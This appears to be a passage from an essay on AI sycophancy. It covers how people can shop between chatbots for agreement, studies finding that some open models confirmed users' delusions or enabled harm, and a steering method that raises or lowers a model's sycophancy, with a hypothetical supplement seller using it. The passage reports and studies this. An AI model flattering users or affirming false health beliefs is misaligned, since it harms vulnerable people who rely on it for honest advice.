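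### Switching to a more agreeable model

Training changes only the model that receives it, so Ruth can switch to another model. If she tries ten wordings on a model with a 0.5% flip rate and then ten on one with a 5% rate, her chance of getting a "yes" is 43%, barely higher than if she had used only the second model.

Models still differ a lot in how sycophantic they are. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-4o considerably more sycophantic than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulated users with delusions and looked at the replies that offered emotional support. Between 73% and 81% of these replies from the open models, which anyone can download, also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with fewer than 5% from the two proprietary models.

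Someone could also make a model agreeable on purpose. Yang and colleagues found a direction inside each of their three open models that they could push one way to raise sycophancy and the other way to lower it. A company selling adrenal supplements could use this method to make a model more sycophantic.

It is unclear whether many people would switch. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred an agreeable chatbot when they discussed a personal quarrel, and Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants who made choices about money and similar matters did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot, and they weren't more likely to seek AI advice on the tasks where it polarised them most. People may want agreement much more about their own conduct than about an investment.

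Ruth's belief about her body is closer to the first kind, and she has already changed doctors over it. Her neighbour will probably ask whichever chatbot is on his phone. A more consistent model would protect him, and he would never know that a more agreeable one existed.
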